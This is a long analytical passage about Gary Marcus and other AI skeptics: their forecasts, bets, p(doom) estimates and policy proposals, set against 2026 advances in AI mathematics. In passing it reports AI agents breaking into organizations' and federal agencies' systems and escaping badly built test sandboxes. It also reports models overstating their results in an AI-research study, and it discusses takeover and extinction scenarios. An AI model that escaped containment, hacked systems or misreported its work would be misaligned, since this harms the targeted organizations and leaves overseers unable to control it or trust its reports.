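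Marcus would have preferred a proposal he had written a month earlier with Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament. They wanted a temporary ban on wide deployment, but not research, until governments had rules modeled on those for medicines, requiring gradual release and evidence of safety. Their proposal fits his reasons much better than the letter's limit on training does.

In the same post he rated his worry at 9 out of 10, up from 6 a year earlier. His opinion of LLMs need not have changed, because he attributed the increase less to advances in the technology than to how people were behaving. Microsoft, for example, had left its Bing chatbot running after a notoriously strange conversation with a reporter.

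That spring Hinton left Google and spoke publicly about misinformation, misuse and machines that people might not be able to control. Marcus agreed "with every word", although the two disagreed about whether language models understand. Marcus had already called, in a TED talk and in The Economist, for an International Agency for AI, a neutral nonprofit where governments, companies and academics would work on both rules and technical solutions.

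On May 16, 2023, Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He proposed a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, an agency that could keep monitoring products and recall them, and funding for safety research. Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman* reported on the two men's unlikely agreement about a new agency. In his opening remarks, which TIME published as *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech*, Marcus described himself as someone who "genuinely loves AI" but was increasingly worried. In written answers to senators the next month, he also wanted Congress to update copyright laws written before machines could take in human work so quickly (Marcus, 2023, *Replies to Senate Queries*).

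The same view led him to refuse to sign the extinction statement two weeks after the hearing. In an AFP interview carried by CGTN, he said it was fair to ask why people who believed in an existential risk were building the technology at all. He described a more indirect danger, in which someone might use AI to manipulate markets, Americans might wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute might escalate into nuclear war. This could happen even if the AI were not intelligent and had no goals of its own.

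His 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, again called for a regulator like the FDA. He also supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill was aimed at catastrophes that very capable models might cause. Even a skeptic who sees only a 5% chance of being wrong about scaling can easily justify requiring a safety plan, since it burdens developers much less than a pause would.

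### How his p(doom) changed

In May 2025 Marcus debated the podcaster Liron Shapira. The description of the episode, *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, gives Shapira's p(doom) as about 50% and Marcus's as less than 1%. Marcus thought catastrophe was likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely".

Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus raised his estimate to "maybe 3%" because of Musk. Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4, whose outputs repeatedly expressed a fondness for Hitler, and Musk had said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Marcus listed eleven conditions that might together lead to disaster, including worldwide influence, a desire for military contracts and an AI with great power that was "not necessarily very smart". He thought Musk met them, or soon might. Marcus was no more impressed by LLMs than before and still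 considered Grok a long way from AGI.

A change from 1% to 3% can be enough to justify a measure. In the earlier example, it raises p × r × H from 5 to 15, above the cost of 10, without counting any ordinary harm. Marcus's opinion of one man therefore strengthened his case for restrictions, although an estimate of extinction fits p only loosely.

Marcus's 3% estimate was low by the standards of people who build AI or used to. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's estimate of extinction as 10–20% and Musk's as up to 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, but that category is broader than extinction. In September 2026 Marcus described his p(doom) only as low, so it isn't clear whether his estimate was still 3%.

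In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the Times Literary Supplement, Marcus explained why he thought AI was unlikely to cause human extinction. He argued that people live all over the world, differ genetically and are resilient. If machines tried to take over, people would fight back, and though there might be casualties, some would survive. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) still thought the book had "a lot going for it" as a call to take AI risk seriously, but he found its account of how everyone would die unconvincing.

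This argument is strong for a single accident, epidemic or war, where chance and distance save some people, but weaker for an opponent that plans ahead and looks for survivors. Marcus accepted that machines would presumably become superintelligent eventually, and people have no experience of surviving an enemy like that. He is right, though, that those who predict extinction have to explain how it would happen, because a motive and great intelligence don't automatically give a machine the means to cause it.

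### The boycott essay of September 2026

Marcus published his call for a boycott on September 9, 2026, and quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic near the top. Hubinger had written on September 8 or 9, depending on the time zone, that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Marcus didn't accept the estimate and said companies might be exaggerating. He cited Hubinger's post as evidence of recklessness, arguing that people who believe such a thing and carry on are taking an enormous risk with everyone else's lives, whether or not the belief is correct. Marcus himself feared AI-generated pathogens, wars started or escalated by AI disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure.

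Marcus wrote that the machines were "too unreliable, and hence not worthy of our trust", rather than "too smart", and that people were rapidly giving them too much power. He wanted to pause "building (or at least deploying)" what he called incorrigible AI, meaning AI that people can't trust or align with human values. He also wanted developers to stop giving such systems access to the internet. Safety researchers usually use "incorrigible" more narrowly, for a system that resists correction or shutdown.

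The words in parentheses cover very different policies. A ban on deployment alone would be close to what he had wanted in 2023. But Claude's break-ins happened during security tests, so a ban on public release would not necessarily have prevented them. A ban on internet access addresses them more directly, although the models had that access by accident.

Marcus opposed a permanent ban on AI or on superintelligence, and would lift the pause if the labs got "their house in order". Whether he signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025 is unconfirmed, but his position is compatible with it. The prohibition that Hardin quotes would also end, once there was scientific consensus and public support. Marcus asked instead for reliable and trustworthy systems.

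His technical remedy is the weakest part of the essay. He wanted developers either to make LLMs more reliable or to start again with determinism as the central goal, because deterministic search engines and route planners have never hacked a website on their own. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be wrong. A developer can make an LLM nearly deterministic by having it always choose the most probable next word, and it will then repeat its mistakes. Parnas thought nobody could trust missile-defense software, which was conventional software. A route planner is safe mostly because it does one limited job and has no means of doing much else.

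Marcus turned to a boycott because he had lost faith in the government. In 2023, senators had seemed to want to act, but Congress had not voted on anything substantial, and he thought the White House was too close to OpenAI. He called a boycott "a last but possibly necessary resort". He answered the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that it was time to make a deal with China.

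The next day he criticized the people he calls Doomers. He wrote in the Anderson Cooper essay that a decade of their warnings had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, since investors "toss in billions more" after each one. He listed the pause letter among their publicity successes. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had made a similar objection to the letter in 2023. Marcus, who had signed it, accused its critics at the time of dividing people who should have been working together. His opinion of the pause had changed much less than his opinion of its other supporters.

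He continued to ask for binding rules that autumn. On September 29, the day technology executives met President Trump, PBS News interviewed him for *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). On October 5 the New York City Council held a hearing on AI after AI agents had repeatedly broken into systems, including those of several federal agencies. Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026) listed representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the witnesses, along with former employees of three AI companies. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that insiders called for greater oversight.

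On Fox Business, Marcus predicted that AI would lead to loss of life and said that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). The prediction is hard to evaluate because it has no date or number, and people will disagree about whether AI caused a particular death.

### Forecasts and bets

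Many of Marcus's forecasts are specific enough to check.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong about what AI would be able to do |
| 2023: GPTs "regurgitate ideas; they don't invent them" | Refuted as a claim about where such models would stop |
| 2024: no AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Right |
| July 2024: the generative AI bubble will begin to burst within 12 months | Wrong |
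| July 2024: LLMs will never be generally reliable | Still standing |
| July 2024: no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI | Open |
| February 2025: pure scaling has failed to produce AGI | Right, but narrower than the 2022 claim |

Marcus gave his forecast about the bubble a 12-month deadline in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024). He wrote that generative AI would "soon flame out", because it had reached a plateau, had no killer app and still made things up. More than two years later, according to Axios, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. The stock market fell that November, and a crash may still come, but both are too late to make the forecast correct.

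Marcus has also changed the emphasis of his defense of the 2022 essay. He wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental* that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns". He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay had been about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That was partly true, but he had also written that models might already be reaching diminishing returns, and had cited poor progress on reasoning and common sense. Those were claims about the near future, and AI got much better at both reasoning and common sense.

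By February 2025, Marcus was writing that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI", according to *Gary Marcus*, Fortune's list of his articles. Pure scaling means making the same kind of model larger and training it on more data. Developers had also begun to rely on other methods, such as rewarding models for correct solutions and letting them reason at length before answering. The claim is true, but it is weak evidence about what LLMs improved by such methods can do.

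His bets are a better test, since he had to write down the conditions in advance. In June 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged Musk's forecast of AGI by 2029. AI would have to do at least three of five things:

- follow a film and explain the characters' motives;
- do the same for a novel;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
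- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description;
- turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Musk had not responded when the article appeared. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. An investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus would have won, because at the end of 2025 the best models still lacked abilities that any adult has, such as retaining new experiences over a long period.

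In December 2024 Marcus did find an opponent, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. They kept the film, novel, code and proof tasks and dropped the cooking. They added learning a new video game within hours, writing brief biographies without making anything up, and writing legal briefs without made-up cases. They also added producing Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

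If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges will decide, allowing roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. At these odds, Brundage breaks even if AI has about a 91% chance of succeeding, so Marcus could sensibly take the bet even if he thought he would probably lose. Marcus and Brundage added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

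Another advantage for Marcus is that he wins if AI fails all three prize-caliber tasks, since it can then score at most seven. An early group of 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning. But forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030, a test very like the one he had offered Musk.

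### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

The 2026 results went far beyond anything in Marcus's earlier writing about LLMs. In May an OpenAI model disproved the belief about unit distances. In September mathematicians and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, explains that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, but the case without a force remained open. OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing for its 166-page solution, and a model checked the answer in Lean.

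Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which a mathematician writes each step of a proof as code. It accepts a step only if the step follows from its rules. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to check the argument line by line.

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. This conjecture from 1859 describes how closely the prime numbers follow a regular pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

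Marcus praised these results but doubted that they meant much outside mathematics. Most of what he published about the unit-distance result in May was an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport compared AI to software that lets architects attempt more daring buildings but is not a better architect than they are. He also quoted the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who thought the model had succeeded by patiently following paths that a person might have dismissed as a waste of time.

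Newport observed that earlier AI work in mathematics had often surrounded an LLM with elaborate tools, whereas this model had worked through the problem by reasoning at length in words. This counts against Marcus's 2024 claim that LLMs "literally can't sanity-check their own work". A model that finds a valid counterexample this way must be able to reject at least some of its own bad ideas, even if mathematicians later extracted the proof and rewrote it.

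In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (October 2026), Marcus complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed its procedure or the model's design and failure rate. He wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data. His complaint was reasonable, and some of the missing information soon appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which means it made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) found that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check.

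These figures count against two explanations Marcus gave in November for the Riemann proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months and that current AI couldn't have done it alone. He may well be right about that proof, but in October a model had made progress on hundreds of open problems with very little guidance, so new mathematics doesn't always require human direction.

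Marcus's other explanation was that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and its library mathlib, more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. This again fits the Riemann proof better than the October papers, more than half of which had no checkable code. OpenAI may still have used Lean in training, as Marcus suspected.

He also wrote that the 250,000-page proof had so far yielded no general lessons about mathematics and, as far as he had heard, no new concepts. He wrote this two days after the announcement, when nobody could have read more than a small part of the proof.

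### Whether the success extends beyond mathematics

Marcus's best argument is that a very unreliable model combined with a perfect checker makes a reliable system. If a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts, but makes 500 independent attempts and the proof checker Lean rejects every wrong one, the chance of getting at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. If 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct, 99 bad ones also get through, so nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong. In medicine, business or law, people often have no checker that good, or have to wait years for the result. This explains how AI could transform mathematics while remaining unreliable in other work.

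Marcus compared the Riemann proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalize to much else. The comparison fits Lean and mathlib, which are useful mainly for mathematics, but not Claude. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software, and they have beaten standard campaign advertisements at political persuasion and broken into real organizations' computers.

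He also cited Anthropic's share price as support, since it had hardly moved after hours. That isn't good evidence about generality, because a share price depends on expected profits and the Riemann hypothesis was never likely to bring in much money. Investors may also have already expected such progress.

AI research is a more useful test because it has no equivalent of Lean. Researchers can measure whether a new training method works, but experiments are expensive and their results can mislead. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes two models' attempts to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't been exposed to. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results, a problem much like the one Davis and Marcus had complained about in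 the 2025 Olympiad proofs. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model and the experts designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 experts. This efficiency had been doubling about every three months, so on that trend a model from about four months earlier would only have matched the best human attempts.

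The two studies tested different abilities. A researcher can be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still fail to come up with a new method, particularly when the experiments have to be expensive. Together, the studies support a narrower claim than the one Marcus began with. AI's success clearly isn't limited to formal proof, since no proof checker can verify the choice of which experiment to run. But Marcus still has good reason to doubt that a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can invent equally well in other fields.

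### The charge of shifting standards

In September 2026, before the Riemann proof, Aaronson complained about a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can now solve a Millennium Problem or escape from its sandbox, and that nobody ever denied it, although they had denied it. Then they name something else AI must do before they reconsider. He tried to judge himself by the skeptical position of 2006, when he and his colleagues would have treated such events as the time to panic. He concluded that he had been wrong and Yudkowsky right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

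Aaronson's complaint didn't name Marcus, but others had made a similar one about him. The wiki page *Gary Marcus* quotes Scott Alexander's observation that later versions of GPT quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus listed. Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He thought it odd to treat such mistakes as proof that a system lacked something essential, when children make them too.

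Marcus replied in November that, "Exactly as I predicted in 2024", verifiable methods had helped mathematics more than other fields. His July 2024 essay supports part of this claim. In it, he praised AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with Lean and reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he expected more from such combinations.

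But the prediction he claims credit for only compares mathematics with other fields. It would be true whether AI had become slightly useful in mathematics and useless everywhere else, or had solved every open problem in mathematics and half of those in biology, so it doesn't show that he foresaw progress on the scale seen in 2026. The same 2024 essay said that generative AI had reached a plateau, and in spring 2025 he and Davis were emphasizing LLMs' poor performance on Olympiad proofs. They were right about those models, but within about 18 months AI had helped settle the most famous open problem in mathematics.

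The change in his bets also gives the charge some support. In 2022 he and Wadhwa counted success at three tasks out of five as AGI, and none of the five required prize-caliber work. In 2024 the standard was eight out of ten, including at least one prize-caliber task. Brundage freely accepted those terms, and both men said publicly that some tasks were at the limit of human ability, so nobody was deceived. But an AI that passed the first test and failed the second would have met the definition of AGI that Marcus endorsed in 2022.

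Marcus has not changed his position on reliability. He asked for trustworthy systems in 2022, in 2023 and in the boycott essay, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has little bearing on whether an agent will stay within its instructions. Most of the measures he proposed also depend on his claim about reliability. His failed forecasts about mathematics and the AI bubble are therefore good reason to distrust his next forecast about what AI can't do, but little reason to reject safety reviews or liability.

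They do weaken his confidence that superintelligence isn't near, and that confidence is part of why he worries so little about extinction. The Brundage bet won't settle whether superintelligence is near, because Marcus can win even if an AI system does seven of the ten tasks, including making a Nobel-caliber discovery with little or no human help.

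## Other skeptics as systems improved

Marcus kept most of his doubts as AI improved and continued to call for restrictions. Others who had doubted AI, or had not expected it to improve so fast, reacted differently to the same systems. The table compares four who have spoken publicly about both AI's abilities and how to respond to them.

| Person | Doubt | Concern | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Before 2023: didn't expect progress this fast. 2023: gave up that view | 2023: disinformation soon, perhaps harmful autonomous systems later. 2025: wanted AI that can't harm people | 2023: the pause. 2025: a prohibition on superintelligence |
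| Arvind Narayanan | 2023: the pause letter exaggerated. 2026: AI changes society slowly, barring a discontinuity | 2023: mostly present harms. 2026: also loss of control if AI research no longer needs people | 2023: against the pause. 2026: regulate AI that improves itself |
| Yann LeCun | 2022: training on language alone will never approach human intelligence. 2026: LLMs are a dead end, but mathematics and software are exceptions to their limits | 2023: a takeover is very improbable. 2026: unworried about extinction or rogue agents | 2023: regulate products, not research. 2026: safety standards, no slowdown |
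| Melanie Mitchell | 2022: high scores may not require humanlike understanding. 2026: same view | 2025: warnings of superintelligence lack evidence. 2026: people can't tell when to trust AI | 2026: describes two approaches to regulation, endorses neither |

Bengio was never much of a capability skeptic, but he said his expectations changed because progress had accelerated unexpectedly. The Decoder reported that when he signed the superintelligence statement in 2025, he wanted new AI systems to be "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, is a borderline case because she has discussed measures without choosing one.

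This section omits some well-known people. Vardi signed the pause letter, but his stated objections were to the letter, not to claims about what LLMs can do. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, has warned for years about AI's risks to society, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Experte Toby Walsh*, but those warnings don't show that he doubts AI's capabilities.

Four people can't show how skeptics in general reacted. Choosing well-known skeptics adds a bias, because journalists are more likely to report a change of mind. Suppose 50 of 1,000 skeptics change their minds, and journalists write about 40 of those 50 but only 95 of the other 950. Then about 30% of the skeptics in the news have changed their minds, six times the true share. Public statements can also differ from what a person has been thinking, as Douglas Hofstadter's did.

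### Doubts that gave way

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, won a Pulitzer Prize for his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. His energetic criticism of GPT-2 and GPT-3 persuaded many people that deep learning had poor prospects. In a 2023 podcast, he said that having his core beliefs about the world collapse was "a very traumatic experience" and that he thought humans would soon be eclipsed.

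The blog post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* points out that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. Years before the podcast, he had told about 20 Google engineers that he was terrified. The podcast therefore marks when his public position changed, but he had begun to worry much earlier.

He also kept some of his doubt. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him warning against treating systems with no experience outside text as "perfectly reliable authorities about the world at large". He thought this mistake would undermine truth if enough people made it. So he feared both that AI would surpass people and that people already trusted it too much. These fears are compatible, since current systems can mislead people even if only later ones can surpass them. But neither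 fear seems to have led him to back a particular measure.

The programmer Andrej Karpathy changed his mind much faster. In October 2025 he called AI agents slop and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) uses his reversal to ask what people could have learned so quickly, and whether they were interpreting it correctly.

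This is probably partly because Karpathy doubted how well AI could do work he does himself, so he could test his view by using the product. Nobody can test a claim about AGI or extinction that way. His new opinion of coding agents also doesn't commit him to supporting any restriction, since a programmer who finds an agent astonishingly useful may want governments not to regulate it.

Doubts about AI's mathematical ability also went out of date quickly. The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argued in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". They sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, for instance, used algebraic number theory, and they thought an expert in that field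 would probably have found it if they had looked. They said AI had not yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts appeared within two months and the Riemann proof within three. The comparison with experienced mathematicians now looks badly wrong. Schneier and his co-author's narrower claim about new theory may still hold, since it isn't yet clear that the Riemann proof contains new concepts. But they had also written that the distinction might not last long, and guessed that AI would become capable of conceptually new mathematics "sooner rather than later".

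### LeCun's exceptions

LeCun is still skeptical, but his doubt has narrowed. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if trained until "the heat death of the universe". Mitchell quotes this in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, and explains that the claim covers less than it seems to, because chatbots get so much further training that they are no longer simply language models.

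In April 2026 LeCun still saw the LLM approach as essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026). He wants to build what he calls world models, which would learn from video, audio, scientific data and other sources as well as text. They would predict the state of the world after a possible action, and could plan by comparing the predicted results of different ones.

By October he was making exceptions for mathematics and software development. At a press event in Seoul, he said that in other areas today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. 박 (2026) reported this for the Korean news site inews24 in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

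These two exceptions make sense because a computer can check many answers in both fields. But they may not be enough, since AI has also out-argued debating champions and chosen AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. If LeCun has to keep adding exceptions, we will eventually learn very little from the claim that AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge.

LeCun's concern hasn't risen. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, are deeply concerned about AI's risks, but he isn't. When asked about superintelligence at a 2026 summit in India, he replied "Possibly not in mine", meaning his lifetime (*LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026).

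LeCun was equally unworried about the year's rogue-agent incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain agents during tests. He thought many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

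He has a point about the sandboxes. The Claude break-ins also began with a misconfigured test environment, and better containment would have prevented most of them. But it doesn't follow that nobody needs to worry. An OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint about cybersecurity that week and considered it a main reason AI might cause "great harm to the world". If labs can't build a secure sandbox for today's agents, they will have more trouble containing stronger ones.

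In Seoul, LeCun said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. But aircraft makers have to follow safety standards because regulators can ground their planes, so the comparison is a good argument for compulsory containment standards. Such standards would also fit his 2023 willingness to regulate products, except that these incidents happened during tests, and a rule that covered tests would apply to research he wanted to leave unregulated.

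Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer who now works at the French research institute Inria, also saw little reason to change his mind. In 2019 he published an article subtitled "The Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet". In an interview with Cerf (2026) for *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said the autumn's debate about extinction was harming young people and technological development. He attributed much of the alarm to naive 25-year-olds at AI companies who had never built real products with proper discipline. LeCun also blamed it on the paranoia of effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI.

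They may be right about some of these people, but explaining why someone is afraid doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. The explanation would fit equally well whether or not agents were becoming more dangerous, so it isn't evidence either way.

### Tools, agents and Mitchell's undecided question

Mitchell accepts in her essay that AI has won Olympiad gold medals and helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. She still doubts that it understands the world as people do, because it fails in ways that people don't.

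One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, and the size of those five is irrelevant. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this. Those models are now old, so the result doesn't show that current ones would do worse too. Mitchell's broader complaint is that success on one problem predicts success on a similar one much less reliably in AI systems than in people. She calls this "jagged intelligence", a term already in use.

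She has consistently criticized warnings about superintelligence. In September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she disputed Friedman's evidence that AI had taught itself new languages and that chatbots pursued hidden agendas. She thought training data could explain his examples. Friedman wanted the United States and China to regulate AI together. Refuting his examples removes one reason to do so, but there could be others, such as the hacking incidents of the following year.

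In the 2026 essay, she argues that the way people picture AI influences how they regulate it. People who see it as a tool might regulate its uses as they regulate medical devices or cars. People who see it as an agent that could go rogue might limit the computing power used for training, or demand compelling evidence that it won't deceive anyone. She doesn't choose between these policies, and ends by saying society needs to find a way to decide what AI should be used for.

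Many useful measures don't depend on whether AI is seen as a tool or an agent. A lab that tests software able to break into other people's computers should isolate it from the internet either way. Mitchell's evidence about jaggedness is already a good reason to test AI in the exact job it will do, since success at a similar job may not carry over. The distinction matters more for limits on training, because those depend on what a system might do that nobody has yet seen it do.

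### Who signed the superintelligence statement

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 should have been fairly easy for LLM skeptics to sign, since they didn't expect LLMs to become superintelligent. The Future of Life Institute has counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The names it displayed first included Bengio, Hinton, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. They did not include LeCun, Narayanan, Mitchell, Hofstadter or François Chollet, though some of these skeptics could appear further down the list.

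*New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a blog post from that week, argued that even the statement's loudest opponents had little to lose from it, because they didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, opposed the statement as a call to stop AI, although he had said he didn't expect even AGI any time soon.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued that such a prohibition might do harm early on, because he didn't see how existing research could continue if superintelligence had to be proven safe first. He also feared that enforcement would require a global organization with enormous power. Max Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement.

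Ball's worry is reasonable when applied to a law, because a law would have to specify which experiments count as developing superintelligence. It is a weaker reason not to sign a statement of aims, unless signatures make a badly written law more likely.

Another drawback applies particularly to skeptics who are building an alternative to LLMs. LeCun founded AMI Labs to pursue his own approach. Chollet, who created a well-known test of how AI handles unfamiliar puzzles, co-founded a startup to work toward AGI through program synthesis, in which AI writes a new program for each new problem. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that the era of reaching intelligence simply by scaling up models is over.

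If these skeptics are right, LLM companies will never build the superintelligence that the statement prohibits, but AMI Labs or Chollet's startup might. One reader of the blog post argued that anyone with a true AGI could turn it into a superintelligence by adding hardware. If so, the statement would come very close to prohibiting what the skeptics are trying to build. Supporting it could therefore restrict the work of someone who thinks only that their competitors have chosen the wrong method, while someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible or centuries away would give up little.

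According to a podcast summary on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Chollet expects significant developments in AGI around 2030 and says that people are unlikely to stop AI progress. He could doubt that a ban would work whether or not he wanted one.

### What better AI should do to each worry

An improvement in AI shouldn't affect all skeptics alike, because they worry about different things.

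Someone who supports a measure in case AGI arrives sooner than expected should worry more as systems improve, though how much more depends on what they expected to see. Suppose a skeptic gives a 1% chance to the view that current methods will soon produce dangerous capability, and AI then does something that was four times as likely if that view is correct than if it is wrong. The odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 3.9%. In the earlier example, that is enough to justify the measure even if the measure prevents no ordinary harm.

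If the result was equally likely either way, the probability stays at 1%. LeCun can argue that success in mathematics is such a result, since answers there are easy to check. That argument would be more convincing from someone who had made the exception before the success. A skeptic who decides after each new result that it was to be expected can go years without changing their mind.

Bengio's reaction fits this reasoning well, because faster progress increased both his concern and his support for restrictions. Hofstadter's fits only in part, because he was already afraid while he was criticizing deep learning in public. Narayanan has seen no sign that a discontinuity is close, but he wants regulators to act on the development he thinks could cause one. He can take more precautions against being wrong without changing his expectations about society.

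People who worry only about AI's errors should worry less as it becomes more reliable, unless its use grows faster than its reliability. None of the skeptics discussed here has stopped supporting a measure because AI became dependable enough. Growing use may be the reason, and Marcus complained in 2026 that people were giving AI too much power. But skeptics who stop worrying may also stop writing about the risks, which would make their change of view hard to find.

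Misuse should become more worrying when a system gets better at hacking or persuasion, unless defenses improve as quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor moved toward this view in 2026, when they conceded that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals. LeCun didn't, and said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs (train them a little further) so that they don't give dangerous answers. But criminals can fine-tune an open model again to remove the restriction, and the better the model is, the more they gain by doing so.

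Some of the skeptics' worries are about the people in charge of AI more than the technology. Marcus tripled his estimate of the probability of extinction in 2025 because of Musk's conduct, though he was no more impressed by LLMs than before. LeCun also thinks the labs have been careless, but he opposes a slowdown. The two disagree about what follows from that carelessness, and more benchmark results won't resolve their disagreement.

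### Bregman and the skeptics' track record

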